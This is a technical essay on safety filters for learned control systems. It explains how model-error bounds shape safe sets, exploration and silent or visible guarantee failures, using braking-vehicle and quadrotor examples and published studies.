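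At step 58 the tightening would exceed 100%, so no plan of that length could satisfy the tightened constraint. If better feedback halved the squared deviation at each step, the tightening would never exceed 7%, however long the plan.

When the filter can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last plan that worked. If it can't find a plan at the start, it has no earlier plan to follow. This corresponds to an empty safe set, and Wabersich and Zeilinger say that the engineer must then adjust the tightening or improve the model.

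### Margins in a barrier condition

A control barrier function is another way to avoid the grid. It is a function *h* of the state that is nonnegative on a region the engineer has chosen as safe. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit gets stricter as *h* approaches zero. To allow for model error, the engineer subtracts a robustness margin σ from the rate of change that the model predicts:

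$$\dot h_{\text{model}}(x,a)-\sigma(x,a)\;\ge\;-\gamma\,h(x)$$

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. The margin must be at least the largest reduction in the rate that an error within the bound could cause.

For the braking vehicle, let *h* be the distance left over after a worst-case stop, *s* − *v*²/2(5 − *D*). A shortfall of *D* can lower the rate of change of *h* by *vD*/(5 − *D*). With this as the margin, the condition on the commanded braking *a* works out to

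$$a\;\ge\;5-\gamma\,h\,\frac{5-D}{v}$$

At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero and the filter commands the full 5 m/s², so this barrier function certifies exactly the safe set from the table. Further from the wall, the filter requires less braking. With *D* = 2 and γ = 1 per second, a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s at a distance of 12.5 metres has to brake at at least 1.75 m/s², whereas without the margin it would not have to brake yet.

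This margin grows with speed, so an engineer who prefers a constant margin has to set it for the top speed. If the top speed is 10 m/s and *D* is 2, the constant margin is 6.7 m/s. But for a vehicle at the edge of the safe set at 5 m/s, full braking raises *h* at a rate of only 3.3 m/s in the model. No action satisfies the condition there, so the engineer has to choose a smaller region.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe a common weakness of methods that subtract a margin. These methods bound the worst effect of the error, and the region they certify is often only part of the full safe set. Calculating the worst error separately for each state and action can recover more of that set, but usually requires a more detailed description of the error.

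One study compared several barrier functions on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright despite a bounded push. One barrier, derived by hand, in effect assumes that the controller can slow the pendulum at the same rate at every angle. That rate has to be the lowest at any allowed angle, about 0.84 rad/s², which applies at 60 degrees, where gravity pulls hardest. At upright, the controller can slow the pendulum at 9 rad/s². As a result, the barrier limits the pendulum to just under 1 rad/s at upright, although by the equations of motion about 3 rad/s would be safe. Most of this gap comes from how the barrier treats gravity rather than the push, but a crude bound on model error excludes safe states in the same way.

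Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a barrier function that recovered nearly the whole safe set. They also started 20 simulated runs near the edge of each barrier's region, with the push chosen to be as harmful as possible. All the filters kept every run safe, so the smaller regions added no safety in this test.

The margin can also change as the controller learns. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) describes a design in which an adaptive controller makes a drone imitate a simple reference model, and the barrier condition applies to that model. Part of the margin is proportional to the gap between the drone and the model, so it shrinks as the imitation improves. Another part comes from fixed limits on the unknown parameters and remains when the imitation is perfect.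 In simulated flights around a spherical obstacle, the drone hit the obstacle with filters that had no robustness margin, but not with the filter that had the changing margin.

Engineers sometimes widen a bound for a reason other than model error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an artificial disturbance to the analysis so that the filter can return a system to the certified set after something knocks it out. A larger artificial disturbance enlarges the zone from which the system can recover, but shrinks the certified set and makes the filter more restrictive.

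### Where the bound is wide

Two error bounds with the same maximum can leave very different safe sets. Suppose ice covers the last two metres before the wall, where the brakes may lose up to 3 m/s², and elsewhere they lose at most 1 m/s². A uniform bound must be 3 m/s², so the highest safe speed 12.5 metres from the wall is 7.1 m/s. A bound that varies with distance guarantees braking of 4 m/s² for the first 10.5 metres and 2 m/s² for the last two, which raises the highest safe speed to 9.6 m/s.

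Widening the bound in some places does not shrink the safe set. Akametalu and colleagues showed that only the errors allowed along the edge of the set matter. With *D* = 2, the edge is at 3.5 m/s two metres from the wall, and at higher speeds further away. If the brakes were even less reliable, but only at speeds below 3 m/s and more than two metres from the wall, the safe set would stay the same.

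The error can also depend on the action. In the barrier example, the bound allowed a shortfall of 2 m/s² even when the driver asked for only 1.75, which implies that light braking could make the vehicle speed up. For the quadrotor, suppose the whole error of 1 m/s² comes from uncertainty about how strongly the motors push at full thrust. Near the ceiling, the safe action is to switch the motors off, which removes the error. The quadrotor then slows at the full 9.8 m/s² and stops from 2 m/s in about 20 centimetres. A bound that ignores the action still allows for the error, so it requires 23 centimetres and excludes some states that are safe.

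Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, tested both kinds of dependence. They simulated a pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds, and treated its equations of motion as unknown. They trained five neural networks on 300 samples from runs with random actions, and used the average of their predictions as the model. Each network predicted one term that depended only on the state and another that multiplied the action. Wang and colleagues bounded the error in each term at three times the standard deviation of the five predictions, so the bound varied with both state and action.

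They compared the resulting safe set with the true one, which they computed from the real equations, and with the sets from three alternatives:

| Bound on the model error | Computed safe set |
|---|---|
| None (average prediction only) | Extends beyond the true safe set |
| Uniform, from conformal prediction with 5,000 calibration samples and 95% coverage | Empty |
| Varies with state but not with action | Smaller than the set below |
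| Varies with state and action | Inside the true safe set |

Under the uniform bound, the safe set was empty. Even a pendulum that started upright and at rest counted as unsafe, so the bound must have allowed errors that could swing it through 108 degrees in 0.7 seconds against the best possible control. Wang and colleagues explain that the largest errors anywhere in the state space determine the size of a uniform bound. The bound that depended on both state and action recovered the largest share of the true safe set at every training-sample size they tested.

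The uniform bound differs from the varying bounds in both shape and statistical method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of shape. The two varying bounds make a cleaner comparison because they come from the same five networks and differ only in that one replaces the action-dependent error with its largest value over all actions. This change alone made the safe set smaller.

The same team also drove a small wheeled robot with a payload inside a rectangular area. When they used the safe set computed without an error bound, the robot left the area from both starting states they tried. It stayed inside from two nearby states in the set computed with the varying bound. Four runs are too few to establish how reliable the method is, and Wang and colleagues caution that their bounds may not reflect the real errors. The standard deviation measures how much the five networks disagree, and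 networks trained on the same 300 samples can agree and still be wrong.

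## How a small safe set limits exploration and learning

A simulated pendulum can go anywhere to collect data, but a real machine behind a safety filter can collect data only within the safe set, which depends on the current model-error bound. Those data then determine how far the engineer can tighten the bound.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the vehicle that brakes for a wall starts every run 12.5 metres away. It decelerates 2 m/s² less than the model predicts, but the engineer doesn't know this and allows for a shortfall of 4 m/s². She must therefore limit its speed to 5 m/s, although 8.66 m/s would be safe.

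She drives at 5 m/s, brakes fully, and measures a deceleration of 3 m/s² at every speed down to zero. If she knows that the shortfall at a given speed is the same at every distance from the wall, she can now set the bound to 2 for speeds up to 5 m/s. For higher speeds she still has to allow for 4. In the worst case, a faster vehicle slows at 1 m/s² until it reaches 5 m/s, and at 3 m/s² from then on. The second phase takes 4.2 metres, which leaves 8.3 metres for the first, so the permitted speed rises to 6.5 m/s. A test at 6.5 m/s then supplies data for the speeds between 5 and 6.5, and the process repeats. If *v*ₙ is the permitted speed in round *n* and *D* is the initial bound, then

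$$v_{n+1}^2=v_n^2+2(5-D)\left(12.5-\frac{v_n^2}{6}\right)$$

The last bracket is the distance left over after a stop from *v*ₙ at the true braking rate. With *D* = 4, the permitted speed passes 8 m/s after four rounds of tests and then approaches 8.66 m/s. With *D* = 4.9, the first test takes place at 1.6 m/s, and the permitted speed takes 56 rounds to pass 8 m/s. With *D* = 5, the vehicle may not move, so its brakes can't be tested and the bound stays at 5.

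Every round relied on knowing that distance doesn't affect the brakes. If there could be ice anywhere, the permitted speed would stay at 5 m/s no matter how often the engineer repeated the test.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves in general that once a safe set is the largest the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it. That requires some assumption of continuity. The paper describes the end of the process as an equilibrium, in which the safe set is the largest the model allows and the model is the least uncertain that data from that set can support. Its method alternates between computing the safe set and the model. The paper proves that, if the initial bound is valid, the safe set never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows.

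In their simulations of standard control tasks, the method settled within a few iterations and never violated a constraint. It only approximates the equilibrium, because working out everything the data rule out is NP-hard. The equilibrium can also fall well short of the true safe set. For the vehicle with possible ice, the equilibrium is at 5 m/s even if the road is dry.

### The SafeOpt rule

The same loop arises when an engineer tunes a machine by trial and error. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The algorithm searches for the best setting of an unknown system while trying only settings it can already certify as safe. They tested it on movie recommendations and spinal cord stimulation therapy.

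SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives the rule for adding others. A setting *a* joins the safe set if the set already contains some setting *z* for which

$$l_n(z)-L\,\lVert z-a\rVert\;\ge\;0$$

Here *l*ₙ(*z*) is a pessimistic estimate, after *n* trials, of how far *z* is above the safety threshold, and *L* is a Lipschitz constant for that margin.

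Suppose the engineer of the braking vehicle ignores the physics and records only the distance left after each stop. The setting is the starting speed, and she knows that each extra 1 m/s lengthens the stop by at most 4 metres. A run at 5 m/s leaves 8.3 metres, so the rule allows speeds up to 7.1 m/s. A run at 7.1 m/s leaves 4.1 metres and raises the limit to 8.1 m/s, and a run at that speed raises it to 8.5 m/s. If she had wrongly assumed a constant of 1 metre instead of 4, the first run would have allowed 13.3 m/s, at which the vehicle needs nearly 30 metres to stop.

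Among the settings that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain one, rather than simply trying the highest admissible speed. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that, after a limited number of trials, the safe set must grow unless growth is impossible at the chosen accuracy. The proof needs valid pessimistic estimates, which depend on an assumed limit on how complicated the unknown function is.

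The safe set can stop growing early because of measurement noise or because unsafe settings separate one safe region from another. If noise keeps the pessimistic estimate half a metre below the true margin, the vehicle gets no further than 8.5 m/s. Separate safe regions arise when, for example, a controller is stable at low and high gains (the gain sets how strongly it reacts to an error) but oscillates dangerously in between. If SafeOpt starts from a low gain, it will never try a high one, even if a high one works best. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal of such a search as the best setting within the largest safe set reachable from the starting point.

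A machine that moves through states, rather than testing one setting per run, must also be able to return safely from the states it visits. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two variables, the first of which must not exceed 1. The first variable starts at 0.5. One action lowers it to 0.25 but also raises the second variable to 1, which pushes the first to 1.125 at the next step whatever the controller does. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) avoids such states by admitting a state only if the machine can reach it safely and return safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the requirement to machines whose motion is partly random.

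### Learning under overrides

A small safe set can also slow a learner that isn't trying to improve the bound. In their first reported flight, Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor learn to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. Its controller computed thrust as a weighted sum of quantities such as the altitude error, and all the weights started at zero. The safety filter assumed a model error of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction at every state, and this bound stayed fixed during the flight.

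Zero weights mean zero thrust, so the quadrotor fell at first. At the edge of the safe set the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover just above the floor. It stayed near the edge for some time, with control switching between the learner and the filter. At about 40 seconds the learner was able to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the reference, and the filter intervened only during the steep descents.

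Fisac and colleagues explain that the overrides slowed progress because the learner was "on-policy", meaning it improved by observing the results of its own commands. While the filter applied full thrust, the vehicle's motion carried no information about how the learner's weights would have performed. That motion could still have helped estimate the model error, because an engineer can compare the measured acceleration with the model's prediction for any thrust, whether the learner or the filter commanded it. Fisac and colleagues used measurements of this kind to relearn the bound in a later flight.

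The experiment shows that a filter can protect a completely incompetent learner until it becomes competent. There was no comparison flight with a narrower bound, so it is unclear how much of the first 40 seconds was due to the bound's width.

Akametalu and colleagues had already looked for a way to reduce overrides in 2014. They argued that a learner with no information about the safe set will keep driving the system towards the edge, and that frequent overrides can make it learn extremely slowly. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the cost that the learner tries to minimize:

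$$C_{\text{safe}}(x,a)=C(x,a)-\gamma\log V(x)$$

*C* is the ordinary cost of being in state *x* and taking action *a*, *V* is the safety value, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the safe set, where *V* is zero, and hardly changes deep inside it.

They tried this on a simulated cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart had to swing the pole upright and balance it a quarter of a metre from the centre of a one-metre track, without running off either end. Its motor could push with up to 25 newtons, and the filter allowed for an error of up to 5 newtons. In runs of 100 seconds, the learner with the penalty triggered fewer overrides and mastered the task sooner than the learner without it.

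The penalty may also limit learning, because it discourages visits to the edge of the safe set, where data can be the most useful for enlarging it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapts SafeOpt to work without a Lipschitz constant, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. A learner that stays well inside may master its task quickly without narrowing the bound.

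### Proofs that a system can explore enough

Two recent papers prove that a system can stay safe and still learn what it needs. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers a machine that has to learn in one continuous run, with no reset to a starting position.

Their algorithm keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data so far. It looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe region under every one of these models. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state and action where the models still disagree by more than a chosen amount. The machine may never get there, because the optimistic model may be wrong. To show that the attempt is still worthwhile, Prajapat and colleagues use a limit on how far the real path can stray. If the model is accurate to within ε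 at every point along the way and the noise is at most η, then after *h* steps the real and planned paths differ by at most

$$(\varepsilon+\eta)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1})$$

where *L* limits how much the dynamics magnify a difference in one step. If the paths differ by more than this, the machine must have passed through a state where the model wasn't yet accurate to within ε, and it has just taken a measurement there. If they differ by less, the machine has come close to the uncertain state it was aiming for. It learns something either way.

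The proof assumes bounded noise, dynamics with a known limit on their complexity, and Lipschitz continuity. The machine must also start in a known safe region where some controller can keep it indefinitely, and it must be able to steer between any two states in that region within a fixed time. Under these assumptions, with a probability the engineer chooses in advance, the machine satisfies its constraints at every step and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. By then it can certify nearly every policy that is truly safe with a small margin to spare, provided an unbroken path of safe policies connects that policy to one the machine could already certify. As with the controller gains, the machine can't discover safe policies on the far side of a gap.

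The limit on the number of rounds rises at least fourfold when the engineer halves the tolerance ε. Learning everything can therefore take many rounds, so a second version of the algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as its task requires. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone that had to trace a heart shape and a racing car that had to follow a track, with ten random seeds for each. They measured how far each vehicle strayed from the path of an ideal controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much deviation as either of two alternatives, one that never gathered new data and one that explored before starting the task. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

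*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that already works, obtained from a simulator or old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner act but keeps a running total of a cost, such as the cost of hitting obstacles. Before each action, SOOPER adds this total to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over.

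SOOPER also handles overrides differently from the cart-pole penalty. The learner trains mostly on runs simulated in a learned model, and a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives only the reward that the cautious policy could be relied on to earn from there, so it has a reason to avoid the override whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states counteracts the tendency to stay where the model is already accurate. Wendl and colleagues point out that without this bonus, the search may never reach the best policy, because it may lie outside the set that the initial model can certify.

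The theorems assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, and a cautious policy that stays within budget under every model the engineer considers possible. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within budget in every training episode. The average reward lost per episode, relative to the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

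In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues also used it to train a real remote-controlled race car, running at 60 control steps per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit during training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. These experiments measured uncertainty by the disagreement among neural networks, so they are evidence that the algorithm works in practice but do not test the theorem's assumptions.

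Prajapat and colleagues' constraints apply at every step, while SOOPER's budget on expected cost can permit an occasional collision. SOOPER also needs someone to reset the machine between episodes. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and enforcing constraints on particular states as open problems. Both methods need something safe to begin with, so neither helps an engineer whose first error bound leaves the safe set empty.

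### Does conservatism cost only performance?

An engineer might defend a very wide bound by arguing that it can only make the machine slower or less useful. This is correct for the vehicle in front of the wall, which can always stand still.

The defence is weaker when the machine may later have to leave the region where it has collected data. Suppose a wide error bound keeps a quadrotor from flying fast near the floor, and the true error there is even larger than the bound. The false bound does no damage while the quadrotor stays high, but no flight will reveal that it is false. A failing battery could then force a quick landing through states where nobody has measured the error. The bound also matters most along the edge of the safe set, where a cautious learner collects the least data.

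Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Lu and colleagues studied cooling in Google's data centres, where the servers overheat if the cooling stops. The safe fallback is to run the fans and the water flow at very high settings, which is feasible but expensive. Their method starts from this action and gradually widens the range of permitted actions around it, so the operator pays for the excess cooling until the data justify cheaper settings.

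The analysis counts the harm of inaction only if the constraints include it. If they exclude only collisions with the wall, a car that stops in a motorway lane counts as safe, and the theorem doesn't cover the risk to the driver behind it. If the engineer adds the danger of stopping to the constraints, a wide model-error bound may leave no safe state at all. She then has to run the car without a guarantee, keep it switched off, or narrow the bound without new evidence.

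## How a guarantee fails without warning

An engineer who narrows a bound without new evidence may notice nothing wrong afterwards. The safe set is larger, the filter intervenes less often, and its calculations run as before, even if the bound is now false. In a silent failure like this, the bound is false but the system still passes the safety analysis. In a visible failure, the filter has no permitted action to choose from, so the operator at least learns that the guarantee no longer applies.

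Before it acts, a filter based on a control barrier function can check whether any action satisfies its condition, including the robustness margin. Whether that margin is large enough depends on what *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) calls the barrier loss. This is how far the barrier function's value at the real next state falls below its value at the state the model predicted. The filter can't measure this loss until the system has moved. If the loss exceeds the margin, the real system may break the condition that the filter has just confirmed.

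### When no action is left

*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) gives an example of visible failure in a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot. The robot had to stay within 8 centimetres of its starting point and within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of upright, with a single wheel torque to control both position and tilt. These requirements can conflict: if one sets a minimum torque that exceeds the maximum set by the other, no torque satisfies both.

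Fikri's bound allowed four coefficients in a linear model of the robot to be wrong by up to 0.35%. The main test covered all 16 combinations of their extreme values, with a push of up to 12 newtons and a motor limited to 1.18 newton-metres. The robot stayed safe in every run, but the range of permitted torques was only 1.173 to 1.180 newton-metres at its narrowest.

Fikri then simulated the robot's nonlinear mechanics without changing the filter, although the bound did not cover the nonlinear terms. In eight of the 16 runs, the filter had no permitted torque at some point between 1.8 and 2.6 seconds. All eight had the same coefficient at its lowest value. The theorem didn't apply to the other eight runs, which finished, but the filter always found a permitted torque in them, so its output didn't show that the guarantee no longer held.

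The range of permitted actions can be empty even when the bound is valid. In the same study, another filter allowed for any push of up to 12 newtons at every moment, and it had no permitted torque at time zero, when the robot was upright and at rest. The limit on the push was valid, but the motor couldn't supply the torque the filter required to allow for it. Fikri's own filter estimated the push as it ran, so with the robot at rest it had to allow for an estimation error of only about half a newton.

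### A collision from a state declared safe

Suppose the engineer assumes a braking shortfall of at most 1 m/s² for the vehicle that brakes for a wall, but the true shortfall is 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, the filter calculates a worst-case stopping distance of 12.5 metres. It therefore classifies the vehicle as safe at 12.5 metres from the wall and applies full braking there. The brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, so the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits the wall at 5 m/s, 1.7 seconds after braking begins.

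Full braking could have prevented the collision until the vehicle was 16.7 metres from the wall. At that distance, the safety analysis still showed a margin of 4.2 metres. For the next 0.4 seconds, the filter kept accepting the driver's commands even though a collision was already unavoidable.

An alarm that compares measured and predicted deceleration would go off as soon as braking began. It would be correct but 4.2 metres too late, and the vehicle would have no stronger action to switch to.

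Normal driving would not have revealed a fault that limits braking to 3 m/s², because the fault has no effect while the vehicle cruises or brakes gently. A driver who starts to slow down 30 metres from the wall needs only 1.7 m/s². The fault appears only under hard braking, which the filter doesn't command until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. A steady downdraught on a quadrotor is easier to discover because it changes the acceleration at any thrust, so every second of flight supplies a measurement.

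### Why the backup action has the same error

The filter uses the bound to compute the safety value, which determines when it intervenes, and to choose the backup action it then takes. Fisac and colleagues define both the safety value and the backup action using the same game against the same set of errors. In the model, the backup action therefore always keeps the safety value from falling, even if the bound is false, so an engineer can't expose a false bound by checking for this.

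In the braking example, the false bound affects only when the vehicle brakes, since full braking is the best action in any case. A false bound can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose the vehicle could instead slow down by reversing its motor, which reliably gives 3.5 m/s², but couldn't use the motor and the brakes at once. An analysis that assumes the brakes give at least 4 m/s² will choose the brakes. If the vehicle started slowing down 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the motor would stop it in 14.3 metres, but the brakes would not stop it in time.

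Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that once the disturbance leaves the assumed set, the safe action is "not guaranteed to win" the game. Training a neural network to find the most harmful disturbance, as some methods do, doesn't solve this problem. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* points out that the designer still prescribes the set of disturbances the network may use, so even a well-trained network produces no errors outside that set.

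*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes safety filters whose backup policy never uses the output of a learned component, so an error in that component can't corrupt the backup. But a backup policy designed from a model of a machine's motion still depends on that model.

### How a bound comes to be false

Sometimes the bound is an assumption. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026), for example, assumes that a known constant bounds the disturbance at almost every moment.

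An engineer can get such a constant wrong by leaving part of the machine's behaviour out of the model. Akametalu and colleagues found that their quadrotor's rotors responded to commands with a time constant of 0.15 seconds, so they included rotor speed in their model. Suppose the engineer of the invented quadrotor omits a similar thrust lag from her model. In a steady hover or descent the thrust doesn't change, so the lag causes no model error. When the filter intervenes by suddenly commanding full thrust, the model predicts an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², but the real acceleration is zero at first. The error is then five times the bound of 1 m/s². Even if the model is otherwise perfect, a quadrotor descending steadily at 2 m/s needs about 0.65 metres to stop, but the filter leaves it only half a metre.

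A guarantee can also fail without warning when its error bound is extended to states that the machine hasn't visited. In a 2014 experiment, Akametalu and colleagues flew a quadrotor for a minute with a wide bound, and every measurement was consistent with it. They then used the flight data to fit a narrower bound that varied with the state, set at two standard deviations around the estimate. Five seconds into the second flight, the measured disturbance came close to the edge of the new bound. The first flight's data were sound but didn't determine the error everywhere the second flight went. The learned model failed to predict the disturbance in some regions, and the safe set computed from it was too large. Another update produced a safe set between the first two in size.

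A valid bound can also become false when conditions change. Fisac and colleagues flew a light quadrotor with an assumed error of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which was ample for the first 45 seconds. They then switched on a floor fan that blew mainly sideways. The controllers that kept the vehicle level and in place had to work harder, which disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the floor. Without any check on the bound during flight, the vehicle hit the ground repeatedly. Data from the first 45 seconds would have correctly supported the bound, but only for a room without a fan.

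Finally, a controller may favour plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's errors in predicting their results are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, that prediction will be 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. A bound of two standard deviations holds about 95% of the time for any given plan, but fails about 90% of the time for the plan the planner picks.

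Researchers call the general problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the learned model gets wrong and using them to get high returns that it can't get in the real environment. Greater average accuracy doesn't rule this out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order. The paper compares the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, a 1976 warning that rules derived from a model of the economy can fail when people adapt to the rules.

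The size of the effect varies in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted with those they received in simulation. Every planner predicted returns that were too high, by an average of about 2.1 for 10-step plans and about 2.5 for 30-step plans. Part of this gap was expected, because training fitted the value estimate towards the better outcomes. A planner that followed the model's gradients showed no clear sign of exploiting the model's errors more than planners that sampled their plans, although the gradients might have made those errors easier to find. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences on a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The paper suggests that short plans and replanning at every step kept the errors from mattering.

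Those experiments measured rewards, but a safety filter has the same weakness if it supervises a controller that gets more reward for going faster. With the false braking bound, the filter allows the vehicle to travel at up to 10 m/s at a distance of 12.5 metres, where only speeds up to 8.66 m/s are safe. A controller that learns from this reward will move toward states that are in the computed safe set but not the true one. Learned world models make this harder to prevent because they can assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

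### A bound ten times too small

In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues directly tested what happens when the bound is false. They gave a quadrotor a bound one-tenth the size of the initial bound in their earlier flights. To give a standard filter a fair chance, they chose a path that did not deliberately take the vehicle outside the permitted altitudes. They then flew it with two versions of the safety system, both starting from the same safe set.

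The first version was a standard reachability filter, which didn't check the bound in flight. The quadrotor left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice in succession. According to the theorem, it should never have left that set, so even the first breach showed that a premise was false. The standard filter had no way to use this information and kept applying the same safety value and backup action.

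The second version compared the measured disturbance with the bound in flight. It detected the mismatch immediately, imposed the safe action, and shrank the permitted region each time the measurements contradicted the model again. The vehicle retreated to the state with the highest computed safety value and didn't hit the ground. The system then learned a new bound, which gave a safe set about as large as the initial set in the earlier experiment.

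The error was already outside the bound at the start, so the conditions for the retreat's theorem did not hold, but the retreat still worked. Akametalu and colleagues call it the system's "best effort". They describe the test as an extreme case in which the model was wrong everywhere. This made the test hard, because the vehicle had no region where its bound was true, but it also made the error easy to detect. If the bound had been false only in the last half-metre above the floor, measurements higher up would not have contradicted it.

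### Doyle's regulators

A controller can be optimal for its model and still tolerate almost no model error. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is an example. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and its feedback rule chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. With exact knowledge of the state, the feedback rule alone is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the actuator is half or twice as strong as in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no guaranteed tolerance for model error remains once the Kalman filter is included.

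The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let *m* be the real strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

The number *q* is the penalty the design puts on state errors relative to control effort, and σ is the assumed intensity of the random disturbance. A larger *q* makes the feedback rule more aggressive, and a larger σ makes the Kalman filter respond more strongly to each measurement.

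If *q* and σ are both 1, the system stays stable only if the actuator is less than about 5.6% stronger than in the model. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% makes the system unstable. The Kalman filter uses the modelled strength to predict the effect of each command, so when the real actuator is slightly stronger, the estimate is slightly wrong after every command. With large gains in both the controller and the filter, the corrections grow instead of dying out.

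In Doyle's example, raising σ makes the design more sensitive to an error in the strength of the actuator, though he remarks that control engineers often regarded it as a practical way to make a design less sensitive. Raising σ means designing for larger random pushes, and that allowance doesn't cover an actuator error. The design calculation doesn't show the problem, since the regulator is stable and optimal in the model for every choice of *q* and σ. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design separately.

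### Rohrs and the drifting gain

Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains during operation so that the machine behaves like a reference model. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between a command and its effect on the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that this assumption is unrealistic, because every physical system has fast dynamics that its model leaves out.

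In one simulation, the model described a machine by a single lag of one second. The simulated machine also had a fast, well-damped response with a time constant of about 0.07 seconds. No amount of corrective feedback can make the one-lag model unstable. With the fast response included, the simulation's equations imply that a feedback gain above about 17 causes instability. The gain started at 0.65, so the omitted response seemed harmless.

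The adaptation rule moved the gain towards the limit. The rule changes each gain at a rate equal to the output error multiplied by a measured signal. A persistent disturbance enters both factors, so their product contains the square of the disturbance, which doesn't average out to zero. The gain therefore drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts. In one simulation with a target of zero and a constant disturbance, the output held a steady error for a long time, as if the controller had finished adapting, while the gain kept growing until the system became unstable.

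A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the quiet period before instability four times as long.

They also found that the command signal could make the system unstable faster. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the real machine's output lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction reinforces the error it was meant to reduce. A command at that frequency made the system unstable within 20 seconds, but a slightly larger command at half that frequency did not.

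Karl Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, thought that this analysis missed part of the problem. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of gains fit the data equally well. These pairs lie on a line, and a disturbance can push the controller along it until it reaches an unstable pair. Åström proposed using a command that varies enough at low frequencies, or stopping adaptation when the data are uninformative. In both analyses, the controller could track well even when its gains were wrong.

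In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later gave a safeguard for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. Their algorithm stops the gains at a fixed boundary, and they prove that it is robust to unmodelled dynamics.

### What a clean record shows

A record without violations supports a bound only to the extent that a false bound would have been likely to produce a violation. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her bound is false, and that if it is, one flight in twenty will show a violation. After 20 clean flights, the 10% should fall to about 4%. If only one flight in a thousand would show a violation, the same record should lower the 10% only to 9.8%.

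A longer record helps, but it supports a narrower claim than the engineer needs. After 300 independent flights without a collision, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a hundred flights end in a collision. That bound applies only to flights with the same controller, tasks and conditions. The guarantee is supposed to cover any controller, including one that later learns to fly faster and closer to the floor.

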